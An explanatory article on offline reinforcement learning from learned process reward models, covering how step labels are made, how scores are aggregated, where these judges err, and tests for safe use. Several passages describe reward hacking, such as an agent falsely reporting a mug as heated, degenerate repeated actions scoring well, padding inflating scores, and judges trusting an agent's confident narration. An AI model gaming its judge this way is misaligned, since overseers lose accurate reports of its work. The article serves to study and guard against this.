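# Offline reinforcement learning from a learned process reward model, and when it is safe to use it

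## The setting: fixed data, learned step scores, and what safe means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by giving each of its attempts at a task a numerical reward and making highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Offline RL uses a fixed set of past attempts, so the system tries nothing new while it learns. A process reward model (PRM) is a second trained model that scores each step of an attempt. By combining the two, a developer can try to improve a system from old records, without running the system on the real task or paying people to mark every step. But everything the system learns then depends on scores that may be wrong.

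ALFWorld is a text game that researchers use to test language agents (AI systems that act through a series of steps). One of its goals, given in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), is "heat mug and put it in cabinet". The agent types commands such as "go to shelf 1" and "pick up mug 2", reads what the game prints after each, and has 30 steps to finish.

The policy is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next step. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the first command to the last. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, so changing the policy changes how likely each trajectory is. This causes much of the trouble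 with fixed data, because data collected with one policy may contain very little about the situations another policy will reach.

An outcome reward is a single score for the finished attempt, say 1 if a hot mug ends up in the cabinet and 0 otherwise. If the agent finds the mug, heats it, and leaves it on the counter, the outcome reward is 0, even though most of the work was right. A PRM scores each command given what came before. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes the score of step i as rᵢ = R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), where p is the problem and each τ is a step. Some PRMs estimate whether the step is correct, and others estimate how likely the attempt is to succeed from there, depending on how developers label the training data.

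A PRM is one kind of learned judge, meaning any trained model whose score serves as a reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives that replace the environment's reward used in ordinary RL. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the success that the score is meant to represent. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same or falls. For example, an agent that puts a cold mug in the cabinet and reports that it is hot would be hacking any judge that relies on the report. The two rewards can also diverge for more ordinary reasons. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) points out that intermediate steps, such as a call to a search engine, have no answer key, and that better process rewards do not necessarily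 lead to better final outcomes.

A model family is a group of models from one developer or lineage, which share data, design or teachers. Families matter because a judge may make the same mistakes as the policy it scores if both come from the same family. Families can also overlap, because a model from one family can be trained on the outputs of another. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that operate computers by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.0-Flash.

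### What "offline" leaves open

Papers use "offline" in different senses, so a reader can't infer much from seeing it in a title. In the strict sense used by Levine and colleagues, a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, collects the dataset once, training neither changes the data nor interacts with the environment, and deployment begins only after training ends. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) uses "offline RL" more loosely, for a procedure in which the model being trained generates answers, a reward function filters them, and the model is then fine-tuned, after which the cycle can repeat. *rePIRL* (2026) uses the word to classify methods of building the PRM itself. Offline methods learn it from a given expert policy, while online methods learn it from the reasoning model's internal signals or from final outcomes.

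Where the trajectories come from is a separate question from where the rewards come from. The trajectories may come from a log, or the policy may generate them as it trains. The rewards may come from a learned judge or from live feedback, which means acting in the real task or running a real check such as a test suite or an answer key.

Feedback from running code can also be logged and used for training later. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trained code-writing models on CodeNet, a corpus of about 14 million programs with a recorded outcome for each. The reward was +1 for a program that had passed all its tests, −0.1 for one that had failed a test, and −1 for one that had not compiled. No code ran during training. In one experiment in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin,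 Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote new answers to maths problems throughout training, and a program compared each one with the reference answer. Choudhury's agent also produced new actions, but a PRM scored them, and that PRM stayed fixed within each round of policy training.

Offline RL from a learned process reward model (PRM) belongs to the remaining combination, logged trajectories with a learned judge. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, but its scorer is a general language model that wasn't trained as a judge. Its agent works once through a batch of tasks in real applications such as GitHub and Notion. A language model then describes what each attempt achieved, and each recorded action gets credit for how much it raises the probability of that description. *D&A* (2026) does something similar for robots. A vision-language model rates progress through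 each recorded trajectory, and the change in the rating from one moment to the next becomes the reward for that step.

| | Rewards from live feedback | Rewards from a learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Logged trajectories** | Wu and colleagues: existing programs with stored test results | Lyu and colleagues: one batch of recorded tool use, with a model's score for each action. Offline RL from a learned PRM belongs in this cell. |
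| **Newly generated samples** | Lanchantin and colleagues: new maths answers, compared with an answer key | Choudhury: new agent actions, scored by a fixed PRM (frozen-judge online RL) |

Lanchantin and colleagues ran all four combinations, though with one score per answer instead of one per step. On Math500, a set of maths problems, their starting model got 47.4% right. Training on answers generated beforehand raised this to 53.7%, and the runs that kept generating answers during training reached 57.2% to 58.9%. For open-ended requests, a learned judge supplied the reward, and the win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with fixed data and to 83.1% with fully online training. Fixed data produced smaller gains under both kinds of reward. The larger gap, on AlpacaEval, is harder to interpret because a GPT-4 model decided the wins and no live check confirmed its decisions.

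Some methods have features of more than one row. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a recorded history up to some point, has the policy write several new responses there, and scores them with a fixed teacher model. The responses are never executed, so the environment plays no part, but the scored steps are new. Diao and colleagues warn of "supervision hacking", in which the policy gets favourable teacher scores for degenerate responses, such as repeating the same action, and they add simple rule-based penalties against it. Choudhury's training objective also combines recorded situations with newly written actions. The risk of exploitation depends much more on whether the policy in training writes the steps that the judge scores than on whether there is an environment, so both methods go in the bottom row.

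### Why train this way

Live trials can be slow, expensive or harmful. Levine and colleagues cite robotics and education, where data collection is expensive, and driving and healthcare, where it can be dangerous. For agents that work through software, Lyu and colleagues list monetary costs, rate limits and irreversible side effects on production data. For example, an agent that practises on a company's real workspace can delete pages. Lyu and colleagues also argue that simulators, the usual alternative, cannot faithfully reproduce the interconnected state of a live application. Several ways of computing step scores need many attempts from the same intermediate state to see how often they succeed, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) argues that nobody can reset a robot at will.

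Offline training can save time and compute even where trials are harmless. Diao and colleagues measured training steps at least 4.7 times faster than those of a comparable method with a live environment. Wu and colleagues used a single GPU for every run, and the longest took under 30 hours. Their models improved on competition-level problems from a very low starting point, with the larger model's first-try success rising from 1.42% to 2.67%. Offline training may also prepare a policy for online RL. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes a robot policy that first learns from logged successes and failures, with rewards from a learned progress score and predefined rules, and only then starts online RL. It trains in this order because a policy that goes online immediately may keep visiting the same failure states.

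Step scores also help find the good parts of a long attempt. Keeping only successful trajectories discards the useful steps in failed ones, and in tool use most trajectories fail. In the example of the mug that stayed on the counter, an outcome filter would throw away sound finding and heating steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that using a single label per trajectory, rather than one for each step, carries a penalty of one extra factor of H, the number of steps. This comparison assumes that the step labels are correct, but a PRM supplies only estimates.

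### Three tests of safe use

Training of this kind is safe to use if it passes three tests:

1. The trained policy earns more true reward than the policy that produced the data.
2. A high score does not conceal a serious failure.
3. If training has gone wrong, someone will notice before deployment.

The comparison with the data-producing policy is not easy to pass. Lyu and colleagues applied it properly, using Qwen3-32B throughout their pipeline and keeping the benchmark's ground-truth checks for evaluation alone. Average task completion rose from 9.5% to 18.2%. The percentages fit test sets of 28, 28 and 21 tasks, which would make the gain eight more tasks out of 77, so the exact size should be treated with caution. A simpler recipe, fine-tuning only on trajectories that a language-model judge had approved, did not reliably improve the policy. Completion rose only to 12.3%, the average score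 per task fell from 49.0 to 48.4, and completion on Notion fell from 3.6% to zero.

Averages can also hide the most important failures. A policy may complete more tasks than its predecessor but occasionally wipe a database along the way. If the PRM scores those trajectories highly, nobody will look for them, so the highest-scoring trajectories are the ones to check. Research on judges of whole trajectories gives some reason to expect errors there. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use agents, attributes two-thirds of all judging errors to accepting an incomplete task as a success. This was the most common error for every judge in the benchmark, accounting for at least 48% of each judge's mistakes, and verdicts depended far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. These results don't show whether step-level judges make the same mistake, but many of them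 also read the agent's confident narration.

Early notice is the hardest to secure because the PRM's own score, the obvious alarm, can keep rising while the policy gets worse. Choudhury tried an ensemble of reward models trained on different portions of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when the policy began to exploit one of them, but all the scores rose during training. He leaves open how to detect the problem reliably without measuring the success rate. This is a particular difficulty for offline training, which people often choose because live trials are costly. The test seems to require a modest number of those trials before deployment.

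All three tests depend on a measurement of true reward, and that measurement has errors. Wan and colleagues compared a rule-based check with a model judge on about 1,000 computer-use trajectories. The two gave different results on 71, and in a blind re-check people agreed with the judge more often than with the rule. Rules break when an application changes version, and they reject valid answers that nobody thought to list. On most tasks, a live check is more trustworthy than a proxy, but "true reward" in an experiment always means the best measurement available.

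### Reading evidence from the wrong cell

Much of what researchers know about using learned judges as rewards comes from frozen-judge online RL, in which the policy generates new samples and an unchanging judge scores them. In a typical worrying result, Choudhury found that after 400 training steps the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's score kept rising. In a survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues conclude that the advantage of PRMs over outcome rewards is less clear in online RL and that severe reward hacking can occur.

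These findings apply only partly to fixed data. Reward hacking usually requires new samples. The policy happens to generate a step that the PRM overrates, is rewarded for it, and then generates more steps like it. A policy trained strictly on a log cannot be rewarded for a step that the log does not contain. *HarnessMDP* (2026) says that such a learner can amplify useful patterns already in the data but, by the same restriction, cannot directly learn strategies outside them. The online results therefore probably overstate the danger of reward hacking from new samples when the data is fixed.

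Results from online training may understate some risks of offline training. Online training with full rollouts exposes the policy to the situations that its own choices lead to. After offline training, the policy may meet situations for which the log holds no examples, a problem Levine and colleagues call distributional shift, and offline training cannot correct what it does there. A PRM that overrates a bad habit common in the log also does harm without any search by the policy, because offline training will reinforce the habit wherever it appears.

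## How a process reward model is trained and what its scores mean

Offline training reinforces whatever a PRM overrates, so it matters where the scores come from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) describes a common design. A developer takes a language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a score. A special marker follows each step of a trajectory, and at each marker the model uses everything up to that point to estimate the probability that the step is correct. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities match a set of step labels. Developers can get these labels in several ways, and the PRM inherits the errors of whichever method they choose.

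### Where step labels come from

Early PRMs were trained on human marks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman et al. (2023) had people mark individual steps of model-written maths solutions to produce the PRM800K dataset. The marks show where the first mistake, if any, occurs. If a PRM gives the steps scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the probability it assigns to a first mistake at step j is r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ). Training raises this probability for the position that people marked. Training usually leaves out steps after the first mistake, because it is often unclear whether a step that builds on an error counts as correct.

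Human marks are expensive, and they are unevenly split between correct and incorrect steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. One mistake makes a solution wrong, even though the steps before it are right. A PRM trained on these data therefore learns from many more correct steps than incorrect ones.

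Wang and colleagues replaced the human marks with simulated continuations in Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method. The developer cuts off an attempt after some step, has a model finish it several times, and checks each final answer. The label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The explainer *Process Reward Models* calls this a soft label. A hard label would be 1, because at least one continuation reached the right answer.

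These labels are noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 75%, the measured share will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. More fundamentally, a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually recovers from it, and a sound step gets a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. The method also needs an answer key and many restarts from the same point, which are rarely possible with robots or in live applications.

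An alternative that takes less work is to check only the final answer and train the PRM to identify the wrong steps from that result. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) takes this approach and assumes that an attempt with the right answer contains no wrong steps. The assumption seems to hold fairly well in maths. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared model solutions on MATH-500 with reference solutions, and very few right answers rested on invalid reasoning, since it is hard to reach a specific number by accident. When models had to choose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed explanations, as did 44.2% of a smaller open model's. Final-answer labels are therefore likely to be least reliable in tasks with few possible answers.

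Labels can also come from a general language model that reads each solution and marks the first mistake. This requires neither people nor an answer key, so a developer can apply it to almost any log, but mistakes the model misses are labelled as correct steps in the training data. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in reasoning steps, Agrawal and colleagues report that GPT-4o recognised 82.9% of the right steps and 58.2% of the wrong ones. Labels of that quality would train a PRM to score about two in five wrong steps as correct.

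Implicit rewards need no labels. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of the same model, π_ref from before RL and π* from after it. They score an action a in situation s as

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where β is a constant for how strongly RL kept the two versions together. The score is positive if RL made the action more likely. When a model only writes text, each situation follows with certainty from the one before, and the scores along an attempt add up to its total reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. An agent also gets unpredictable responses from users and tools. Oh and colleagues prove that the ratio then no longer recovers the reward, but that it still equals the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that situation.

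The proof assumes that RL found the best possible policy for its objective, which real training only approximates. The ratio inherits any fault in the rewards used for that training, so if they favoured long answers, the implicit reward will too. If the trained model and π_ref are too far apart, general differences in style dominate the ratio, and if they are too close, it carries little information. The ratio outperformed trained reward models across five agent benchmarks, but Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining the word-by-word scores for each task, which may overstate the ratio's advantage.

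Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM without step labels or checked answers. They discard the human marks from the solutions in PRM800K and mark a guess at the first mistake in each one, with a plus after every earlier step and a minus after the mistake. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general language model, assigns a probability to each plus and minus, and the sum of their logarithms measures how plausible the guess is. Each input contains several marked solutions, so the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones. The PRM is a lightly modified copy of the same model, trained with RL to produce guesses with a high joint score. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions with human-marked first errors, the PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at locating mistakes than the base model judging each solution separately.

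Joint scoring is known to fail when every solution in the input is assigned the same error position. The examples then make that pattern look plausible, and the score can become very high regardless of where the real mistakes are. Gadetsky and colleagues correct for this and add a term that keeps the guesses varied. They set the term's strength by watching the training curves for signs of collapse. But the procedure never compares a guess with the true error position, so a mistake that the base model makes consistently could survive.

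### Correctness, chance of success and progress

Depending on its labels, a PRM may measure the correctness of a step, the chance of eventual success, or the progress that the step made. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of solving a maths problem before it writes its next step. With made-up numbers, the three measures might look like this:

| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
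|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Eliminates one unknown correctly | Yes | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| Makes a slip that the policy often notices later | No | 0.45 | −0.15 |

Human marks, judge labels and the unsupervised method aim at correctness. Simulated continuations estimate the chance of success, and implicit rewards for agents estimate progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, write the chance of success after action a in situation s as Qπ(s, a), the average success rate when policy π finishes the attempt. Progress is the change in that chance from one step to the next:

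Aπ(sₕ, aₕ) = Qπ(sₕ, aₕ) − Qπ(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁).

One of their examples shows that choosing steps by chance of success can give a different result from choosing them by progress, the change in that chance. A new step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 in one partial solution, and a new step raises it from 0.30 to 0.50 in another. A rule that keeps the step with the higher chance of success keeps the harmful step, because it started from a better position, whereas a rule based on progress keeps the helpful one. In a log that mixes easy and hard tasks, raw success chances may therefore mostly reflect how easy each task was.

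Chance of success and progress both depend on which policy finishes the attempts. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One possible step is to eliminate y, which is correct, and another is to write 10x + 9y = 25, which is wrong. A very strong policy recovers from the error and reaches x = 1, y = 7 after either step, so both have a success chance of 1 and neither counts as progress. A weak policy fails after both. The two steps get different scores only if the policy is strong enough to succeed after the correct step but not after the wrong one.

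Setlur and colleagues also show that in online RL, adding a policy's own progress scores to the outcome reward leads to the same updates as the outcome reward alone. They therefore measure progress with a separate policy, called a prover. The prover can be weaker than the policy being trained, as long as it distinguishes good steps from bad ones and its judgments do not differ too much from that policy's chances of success.

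In offline training, the scores still reflect the policy whose continuations produced the labels, even as the policy being trained changes. A better policy may recover easily from a step with a low score, and a policy that works differently may fail after a step with a high score, for example because it cannot carry out the plan that the step began. Labels based on correctness avoid this problem, since a wrong equation is wrong whichever policy continues from it. But a PRM still learns to recognise correctness from particular authors' text, and it may be less accurate on other kinds of text.

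### Turning step scores into one trajectory score

Some methods train on the step scores directly. Others combine them into one number per trajectory, for example to keep only the best attempts in a log. The best way to combine them depends on what the scores measure.

The last score suits a PRM that estimates the chance of success, because the estimate at the final step takes the whole attempt into account. The minimum suits a PRM that looks for mistakes, because one mistake can spoil a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) accordingly used the last score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, two openly available PRMs for maths. The product also suits correctness scores, because if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps were, the product is the probability that the solution contains no mistakes.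 The sum suits scores that measure progress, because the intermediate terms cancel and leave the total change in the chance of success. Adding up correctness scores makes less sense, because a longer attempt gets a higher total simply by having more steps.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are two trajectories of four steps each:

| Trajectory | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Sum |
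|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 3.1 |
| B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 2.8 |

The minimum ranks B first, and the other three rules rank A first. If the score of 0.4 marks a real mistake, the minimum gives the better ranking. If the PRM has underrated an unusual but sound step, the minimum discards a good trajectory because of one inaccurate score.

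The product also depends on length. Removing one of A's good steps raises its product from 0.29 to 0.32, assuming the other scores stay the same, although the argument now has a gap. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) falls from 0.73 to 0.69. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how much this matters when a PRM selects one solution from 32. It deleted a necessary step from a recorded solution, put the shortened version into the pool, and checked whether the selection changed. Across seven PRMs and two sets of maths problems, the selection changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by 9.6 percentage points on average. It also changed more often with the product than with the minimum or the last score, by averages of about 10 and 13 points.

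The effect was much smaller for Qwen's PRM, whose developers document the product of the step scores as their rule. In Zheng's stricter comparison, the gaps were 1.3 and 2.0 points, and neither was statistically significant. The choice between product and geometric mean also made little difference to Qwen's accuracy on unedited pools. Both rules selected 447 right answers out of 500 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and they selected 372 and 369 on MATH-500. But they picked different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH-500 problems. This mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answer, but offline training on the selected solutions would reinforce different reasoning depending on the rule.

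### Errors on fixed text

Several groups have tested trained PRMs on text that no policy had optimised for high scores from those PRMs. These tests are closer to offline use than most online experiments are.

Tiwari and colleagues edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the trajectory score changed. Some edits changed only the wording, while others damaged the logic, for example by inserting a false assumption or pairing a solution with a different question. GPT-4o made the edits, a second automated check confirmed that each had the intended effect, and people reviewed the cases where the score changed by more than 0.5. Rewording changed the scores of both PRMs by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases.

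The damaged solutions gave less consistent results. When the numbers in the question changed but the solution did not, the average score fell by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting an assumption lowered the average by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork, although some of Qwen's scores barely moved. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the question entirely, the average fell by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, so both PRMs gave solutions similar scores even without seeing the problem. For solutions paired with the wrong question, the main text and appendix give different results. In the main text, Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly moved, but the average drops in the appendix are 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

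Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent reasoning more than they verify logic. The two PRMs' results may differ partly because they measure different things. Skywork's score estimates the chance of success, and adding a needless assumption to an otherwise unchanged solution leaves the final answer correct. A small drop in that score is therefore reasonable, even though a PRM that scores correctness should penalize the assumption. This explanation does not cover the case where the question is missing, which leaves little basis for either kind of score.

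A PRM's scores can change when a solution's structure changes, even if they hold steady under rewording. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 maths solutions, many with deliberate errors, using edits meant to leave the final answer and its correctness unchanged. Adding redundant steps raised Qwen's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions. Reordering steps raised the Math-Shepherd PRM's score by that much in 32.8%. Phrases such as "clearly" had this effect less often, in 13.9% of solutions for Qwen and 6.5% for Math-Shepherd.

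The results are compatible with those of Tiwari and colleagues. A rise of more than 10% can be less than 0.1 in absolute terms if the starting score is low, and the aggregation rule matters too. Shihab and colleagues show that if a trajectory's score is the average of its step scores, adding m steps to k existing ones changes it by

[m / (k + m)] × (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps).

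Padding a solution raises its average step score whenever the added steps score above the existing average. It cannot raise the minimum step score unless it also changes the scores of the original steps. Many wordy attempts in the log are a reason to avoid averaging, or at least to check how the PRM scores restatements.

In offline training, the most harmful scoring error is probably giving a wrong step a high score. On PRMBench, Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones. If these rates held on data with the same mix of steps as PRM800K, about one in five accepted steps would be wrong. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the leniency to training data with more correct steps than wrong ones and to a training method that fits each label separately. GenPRM-7B was stricter, rejecting 73.9% of wrong steps but accepting only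 52.3% of correct ones.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that when a judge selects one of N attempts and N is large, accepting wrong attempts does more harm than rejecting right ones. Suppose a share p of attempts is right, and the judge accepts every right attempt and a share α of wrong ones. As N grows, the chance of selecting a right attempt approaches p / (p + (1 − p)α), which is 71% for p = 0.5 and α = 0.4. If the judge instead rejects some right attempts but never accepts a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%, though more slowly than with a judge that makes no errors. A fixed log has a limited number of attempts, so rejecting right ones does more harm there than it does when N can grow indefinitely.

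PRISM trains the PRM to give a right step a higher score than a wrong one that follows the same partial solution. To get more difficult pairs, it uses a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, because that step comes too early. This expanded about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels. The share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, a large improvement that still leaves almost half of them accepted.

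A PRM can also fail when the style of the text changes. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) had seven language models solve maths problems. At each step, the model wrote five possible continuations and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose one. All four standard maths models did better with the PRM's help. For example, DeepSeekMath-7B rose from 36% to 48% on MATH-500. The other three were reasoning models, which write long deliberations with doubts and corrections before they answer. Their accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons. Qwen3-8B dropped from 34% to 29.8% on MinervaMath, a set of science and maths questions. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

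Dontsov and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the PRM. With text from reasoning models, a linear formula could predict much of the final score from the second of the PRM's 28 layers, before much processing had happened. With text from standard models, this worked only in later layers. The researchers also identified 50 internal features that were more active on text from reasoning models, and 40 of these responded to formatting, such as spacing and special characters. This suggests that the PRM relies on surface cues, but it is not conclusive, because the search picked out features that differ between the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference. The search also did not test whether changing those features would change the score.

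Other kinds of change seem to do less harm. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 224 questions from recent science and maths exams, where it selected right answers more often than an outcome-trained judge or a majority vote. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that PRMs trained on maths performed about as well on code as PRMs built for code. A new subject may therefore be less of a problem than a new way of writing. The change in writing is a concern for anyone who wants to use an older PRM to score logs from current reasoning models.

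The scores also separate right from wrong solutions less well on harder problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) plots the product of the step scores for right and wrong solutions on three sets of maths problems. On MATH-500, the right solutions mostly had high scores and the wrong ones low scores. The separation was worse on OlympiadBench and worst on DAPO-MATH-17k, where many right solutions also received low scores. Multiplying the step scores may explain part of this. If harder problems need longer solutions, their products will be lower even when each step scores well. For example, 20 steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.36. A developer who filters a log by this product could lose many of the already scarce right solutions to the hardest problems.

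## How a policy is trained on logged data with step scores

The simplest way to learn from a log is imitation. The policy learns to give each logged action a high probability by minimising −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is everything that came before it. This copies good and bad attempts alike. The methods below use the step scores to decide which logged actions the policy copies and how strongly.

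### Copying the better attempts

A developer can combine a PRM's step scores into one score per attempt, discard every attempt that scores below a threshold, and train the policy to imitate the rest. The PRM is used only for the scoring. A higher threshold moves the policy further from the logged data, so keeping the top hundredth of attempts changes the policy much more than keeping the top half.

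Wang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning*, tried this kind of filtering in ALFWorld, using the game's own success signal to select attempts. A small model fine-tuned on demonstrations completed 62.9% of tasks in familiar environments and 67.2% in new ones. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised completion to 79.3% in familiar environments but only to 68.7% in new ones. This kind of filter discards the sound steps in failed attempts and treats barely acceptable attempts the same as excellent ones.

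Reward-weighted fine-tuning keeps every attempt and multiplies its contribution by its reward r. The policy then maximises the average over the log of

r × Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula from the usual RL goal of maximising the new policy's expected reward. That expected reward equals the average of r × u over the logged attempts, where u is the new policy's probability of an attempt divided by the old policy's. u can become very large. But it is never smaller than 1 + log u, so if rewards are never negative, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The only part of this bound that depends on the new policy is the formula above.

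The bound is exact when the new policy equals the old one, so any policy that improves the bound also improves expected reward, at least with enough data to measure both averages. This holds whatever r measures. If r is a PRM's score, improving the bound raises the expected score, which may or may not mean more success.

This method has no separate setting for how far the policy moves from the data, so that distance depends on the spread of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 9 and 10, the best attempt gets at most 11% more weight than the worst, and training is little more than imitation. Mukherjee and colleagues' second version subtracts the average reward for the same task and divides by the standard deviation. Attempts below the average then get negative weights, so training lowers their probability, and the lower bound no longer applies.

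Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in short conversations. A scripted user asked the model to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. The model tried each task three times, and GPT-4o, a learned judge but not a PRM, gave each conversation one overall score, which served as the reward. With instructions to reason before answering, the model trained with the standardised version got 79.9% of ARC's science questions right, compared with 69.9% for the model trained to imitate only the best conversations from the same data.

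The benchmarks' answer keys also provided a check on the judge, GPT-4o, whose scores sometimes disagreed with accuracy. On MathDial, a set of maths tutoring problems, imitating the best conversations earned the highest score from GPT-4o, 2.46 out of 10, but only 4.7% of the answers were right. The standardised version scored 1.88 and got 19.3% right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, training raised accuracy from 27.7% to 70.3% while GPT-4o's score fell from 5.87 to 5.59. The starting accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the untrained model may often have failed to give its answer in the expected form. Even so, a developer with only the judge's scores would have concluded that training made the model worse.

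### Exponential weights and one overrated attempt

Advantage-weighted regression uses the same weighted imitation but makes the weights exponential:

weight = exp(A / β).

Here A is the advantage of an action or of a whole attempt. *HarnessMDP* defines A as an attempt's score minus the average score of all logged attempts at the same task, and gives every action in the attempt the same weight. A PRM allows different weights for different steps. Progress scores can be used as A directly, but scores for correctness or chance of success need a baseline subtracted first.

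β controls how far the trained policy moves from the logged data. A very large β makes the weights nearly equal, so training becomes plain imitation, while a very small β puts almost all the weight on the top-scoring attempt. For a single decision, the weights produce exactly the policy that maximises average advantage minus β times its KL divergence from the logging policy. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a larger β penalises differences from the logging policy more heavily.

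For example, a log might hold four equally likely attempts at one task, which an imperfect judge scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first and last attempts are wrong. Weights proportional to exp(score / β) give the results below. Subtracting the average score first would not change these results, because it would divide all four weights by the same number.

| β | 0.9 (wrong) | 0.8 (right) | 0.5 (right) | 0.2 (wrong) | Mean score | True success |
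|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 33% | 29% | 22% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 33% | 18% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.504 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | under 1% | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The mean score rises at every step down the table. True success first rises slightly, to about 0.51, because mild weighting mostly removes the attempt that scored 0.2, which was wrong. It then falls to 0.28 because strong weighting concentrates on the attempt that scored 0.9, which was also wrong. If the judge had given that attempt 0.1 instead, true success at β = 0.1 would have been above 0.99.

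A single overrated attempt in the log is therefore enough to harm the policy. The same error also affects the other methods. In this example, keeping only the highest-scoring attempt gives a success rate of zero, keeping the top three gives two-thirds, and weighting attempts in proportion to their raw scores gives 0.54.

A result in *HarnessMDP* explains the table and also covers other properties of the log. Let w be the weight of an attempt and Ψ any property of it, such as whether it was right, how long it was or whether the agent checked its work. Reweighting the log changes the average of Ψ by

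ΔΨ = Cov(w, Ψ) / E[w],

where Cov is the covariance and E[w] is the average weight, both over the original log. In the example, with Ψ equal to 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones, the change is +0.004 at β = 0.5 and −0.22 at β = 0.1. Training thus amplifies any habit that goes with high weights, whether or not the habit caused the scores. If a PRM overrates padded solutions, for instance, the reweighted log will contain more padding. The formula describes the reweighted log exactly, but a trained policy only approximates that log and also meets situations outside it.

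*HarnessMDP* shows the effect in a working system. Its policy is a controller that chooses whether a fixed language model will next observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. The only reward is a score for the finished task, based mainly on unit tests in coding and on rubrics elsewhere. Across six domains, the controller checked its work before submitting in 113 of 1,080 test episodes, compared with one episode before training. In research tasks, the rate of premature submission also rose by 25 percentage points.

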